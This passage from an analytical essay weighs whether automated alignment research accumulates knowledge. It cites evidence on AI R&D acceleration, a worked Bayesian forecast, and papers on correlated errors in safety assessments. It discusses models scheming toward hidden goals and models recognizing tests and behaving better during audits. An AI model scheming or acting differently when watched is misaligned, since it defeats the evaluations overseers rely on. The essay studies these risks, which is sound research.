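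The way a company measures its progress also changes the apparent return. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A company that measured progress at large scale would credit its researchers with the full factor of 4, although much of it appeared only because the company bought more computers. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure every few months, as he guesses they do, and asks them to publish the data. Testing an alignment pipeline's methods on a larger model creates the same problem, because a bigger gain there may come from the model's size.

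### Evidence on the pace of AI research in November 2026

METR had access to internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before that, measured by the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence is open to several interpretations.

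Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what such a doubling would require. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Progress on methods depends on labor and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally, this progress grows with the square root of labor, so speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff report a factor of about 12. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

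The assessment changed the AI Futures forecasts considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Davidson also expects full automation sooner but is far from certain that progress will then keep accelerating.

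The doubling may instead come from training models to reason at length. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous author points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's single doubling, in late 2025, may be the same effect.

A second set of data concerns pretraining loss, a model's loss on unseen text before its later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Two years of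 human research and a backlog of unused computing power could then have taken effect at once.

Loss also misses much of the progress made in later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although nearly three years separate them, so OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from those later stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states the same limitation while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Much alignment training happens in those stages, so a falling loss provides almost no information about it.

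| Source | What it estimates | Treatment of accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | When AI will match the best researchers, and what follows | Assumed, as part of research taste |
| Davidson | Whether AI progress will feed on itself | Assumed, with its strength inferred from overall progress |
| METR | How fast Anthropic's models improve | Not measured separately in the published part |
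| Cotra, Denain and Cunningham | How fast OpenAI's pretraining loss falls | Left out |

A company's overall progress shows that results are retained somewhere, since each model starts from the methods behind the last one, but not whether people, agents or new model weights retain them, or whether alignment research benefits. Public contests don't provide this evidence either. In a note on the nanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) warns that agents may know the winning ideas from their training data, that failed ideas leave no record, and that a tiny model may behave unlike a large one. A forecaster who needs a number for accumulation has to get it from experiments on the pipeline itself.

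### How correct findings can add up to a false assurance

In alignment research, a saving of 10% per project is good news only if the findings are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of agents helps align the next. The plan has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). This estimate has to be both low and accurate. The paper sets aside deliberate sabotage and focuses on what could go wrong even if the agents aren't scheming.

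Developers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Two of the necessary tasks are then especially hard to check: judging how much these results reveal about the powerful model, and combining many results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this second difficulty with ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of scheming starts at 50% and each paper divides the odds by three. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, which would make all ten papers worthless and leave the probability at 50%. The overall probability is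 then about 5%, some 3,000 times higher, even though each paper may be sound given that assumption.

The paper gives several reasons to expect worse errors from agents than from people:

- Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby telling the model that it is being tested.
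- Copies of one model share the same blind spots.
- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow.

Human researchers also share errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light, until later experiments and theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not have time to correct a shared error, because a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

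The paper does not measure how often errors coincide, which largely determines whether this argument should worry a particular developer. An observer could estimate this by planting errors in research papers, having several models and people review them, and counting how often all the models miss the same error. If reviewers from different companies miss different errors, a mixed group would provide much of the needed protection.

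Accumulation can make the problem worse. Later projects that reuse earlier findings need fewer resources, but they also inherit any mistakes in those findings. If eight of ten safety results depend on one card about matched training pairs, the developer has closer to three independent pieces of evidence than ten. The developer can detect this dependence from the records that trace each method back to earlier findings, so those records belong in the safety assessment as well as in the test for accumulation.

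Bowkis and colleagues also propose a remedy that would double as a test. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results, which would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from them alone. People could read the short version, and a good score would show that it preserves what the pipeline has learned, though not that the original conclusions were true.

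### The case that alignment looks increasingly solvable

Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, makes the case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*. He relies mainly on automated audits like Petri's. By this measure, Claude models became much better aligned over six months in 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Fairly simple changes to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of harmful behavior in agents.

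Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks in 2025. But he thinks automation can achieve a lot without them, because researchers can now measure progress in several areas. They use PGR for weak-to-strong supervision, audits for the alignment of released models, and automated attacks for how well safeguards contain a model. In his view, people need a system that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work; they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. People could still read and understand what such a system does.

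He also suggests that models could get around weak research taste by trying many things, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments. This is the first growth model, with repeat experiments added to guard against lucky results. It can work well where the score is reliable and the pool contains good methods. But going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts raises the best result by only about 0.6 standard deviations, and more filtering won't help if no method in the pool is good enough.

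The audits are the weakest part of the case, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. Leike's best guess is that such recognition explains little of Anthropic's improvement in 2025. A more recent study, dated November 2026 and included in METR's *Notes*, gives some reason for caution. Across 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, recent models increasingly told the two kinds apart, often because the situation looked fake. The study does not show that this recognition changed the models' behavior.

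### Carlsmith on which research people can evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research into three kinds by how hard the results are to evaluate. The easiest to evaluate are tasks where progress means a number goes up. Experiments like those in ordinary science are harder, but people have a good record of judging them. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can do little more than think about whether it is right.

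Carlsmith expects agents to automate the experimental part first. They could then do an enormous amount of work on better ways to evaluate research, which would help people automate the conceptual part safely. He also distinguishes checking a piece of research from checking the process that produced it. A reader who can't verify every step of a colleague's paper may still trust it if the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. Experiments on how models generalize or deceive could provide similar grounds for trusting an agent.

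The plan requires a demanding form of accumulation, in which work on sycophancy reduces the number of attempts needed on deception and experimental findings also make a different kind of research easier to judge. None of the experiments on agent memory has tested the second effect. An observer could test it by giving reviewers conceptual papers that contain known errors and asking them to find the errors, with and without tools that the agents developed in earlier experiments. If the tools helped reviewers find more errors without making them reject more sound arguments, Carlsmith's route would have some direct support.

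Leike and Carlsmith are both more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, but all of them agree on where the danger lies. They disagree mostly about how much measurable work can help with the rest of the research. Carlsmith thinks failure is plausible for several reasons, including too little time, data and practical effort.

### Why capability research may learn faster

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. If a failure appeared only over days of agent work and each attempt took three days, five agents would need 90 days instead of 48 hours to make 150 attempts.

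The effect of slow feedback depends on whether the research is a repeated search or accumulates knowledge. In a repeated search, having fewer attempts lowers the best result only a little. The best of 15 attempts is on average 0.9 standard deviations below the best of 150. If the research accumulates knowledge, slow feedback also leaves fewer finished projects to learn from. Suppose capability researchers complete 20 projects while alignment researchers complete two, and in both fields each project cuts the effort needed for the next by 10%. The next capability project then takes 12% of the original effort and the next alignment project takes 81%. Accumulation in both fields would therefore widen the gap between them.

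Capability researchers don't always have good feedback either. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because companies have strong reasons to solve evaluation problems that hold up profitable work. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that agents can speed up narrow, verifiable tasks such as making models more efficient, but doubts that this leads to explosive progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also helped run the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the original researchers rejected the agents' two papers on open-ended questions.

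Narayanan and Kapoor may underestimate how far verifiable work can go. Pretraining loss is a single number that a company can measure on every training run, and lowering it makes models better at many other things. Alignment researchers have no comparable number, which supports Chen and colleagues' worry even if much capability research is open-ended.

Amdahl's law, which the newsletter cites, shows how the slow part of the work limits the whole. If agents make a share p of the work k times as fast, then

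overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If half the work is measurable and that half is sped up 10 times, alignment research as a whole runs 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up that half 100 times raises the overall speedup to only 2.0. If 80% of the work is measurable, speedups of 10 and 100 on that part give overall speedups of 3.6 and 4.8. Making more of the work measurable can therefore matter more than making the measurable part faster, and a forecaster should estimate the measurable share, p, before giving a pipeline much credit for accumulation.

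### A worked update

Suppose a developer has 20 measured failures to repair before its next model is due in six months. Its budget covers 15 units of work, where one unit is the amount of work the first repair takes. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The forecaster compares two possibilities. Either each project cuts the cost of the next by 10%, so that all 20 cost 8.8 units, or there is no saving and they cost 20. Before any tests, the forecaster gives accumulation a probability of 30%, or odds of 0.43. Each result then changes the odds:

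new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the pipeline accumulates / chance if it only optimizes)

| Result | Chance if it accumulates | Chance if it only optimizes | Ratio | Probability of accumulation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winners' gains survive retraining | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 34% |
| The lead over random search is large but does not grow | 30% | 50% | 0.60 | 23% |
| Half of the gain carries over to unseen tests | 60% | 30% | 2.00 | 38% |
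| Persistent teams need a fifth fewer attempts than reset teams | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 65% |
| The findings improve forecasts more than unrelated notes do | 60% | 30% | 2.00 | 79% |
| Later methods rarely depend on earlier findings | 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 65% |

The forecaster reached 65% by treating the six results as independent. But they come from the same agents, target model and benchmarks, so one faulty benchmark could distort several of them. As a rough correction, the forecaster halves the weight of the evidence by taking the square root of the combined ratio. This lowers the ratio from 4.3 to 2.1 and the probability from 65% to 47%.

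The forecaster then estimates a 90% chance that the developer will finish all 20 repairs in time if the pipeline accumulates knowledge, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The 20% allows for some repairs being unexpectedly easy.

before the tests: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 20% = 41%

after the tests: 0.47 × 90% + 0.53 × 20% = 53%

A model can still be unsafe after the developer finishes the repairs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the measured failures include every serious one and that the safety assessment has no major hidden error. The probability that the developer finishes in time and the model is safe then rises from 20.5% to 26.5%. If reusing findings also makes shared errors more likely and lowers the 50% to 45%, the probability rises only to 24%, which is a little over half of the original increase.

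The forecaster can use the same calculation to decide which experiment to fund. The persistent teams might have needed as many attempts as the reset teams, a result with a 40% chance under accumulation and an 80% chance under repeated optimization. If they had, and the other five results were unchanged, the probability of accumulation would be 27% instead of 47%, and the chance of finishing all the repairs would be 39% instead of 53%. Repeating the winners' training could hardly have raised the probability of accumulation, because both kinds of pipeline usually pass that test.
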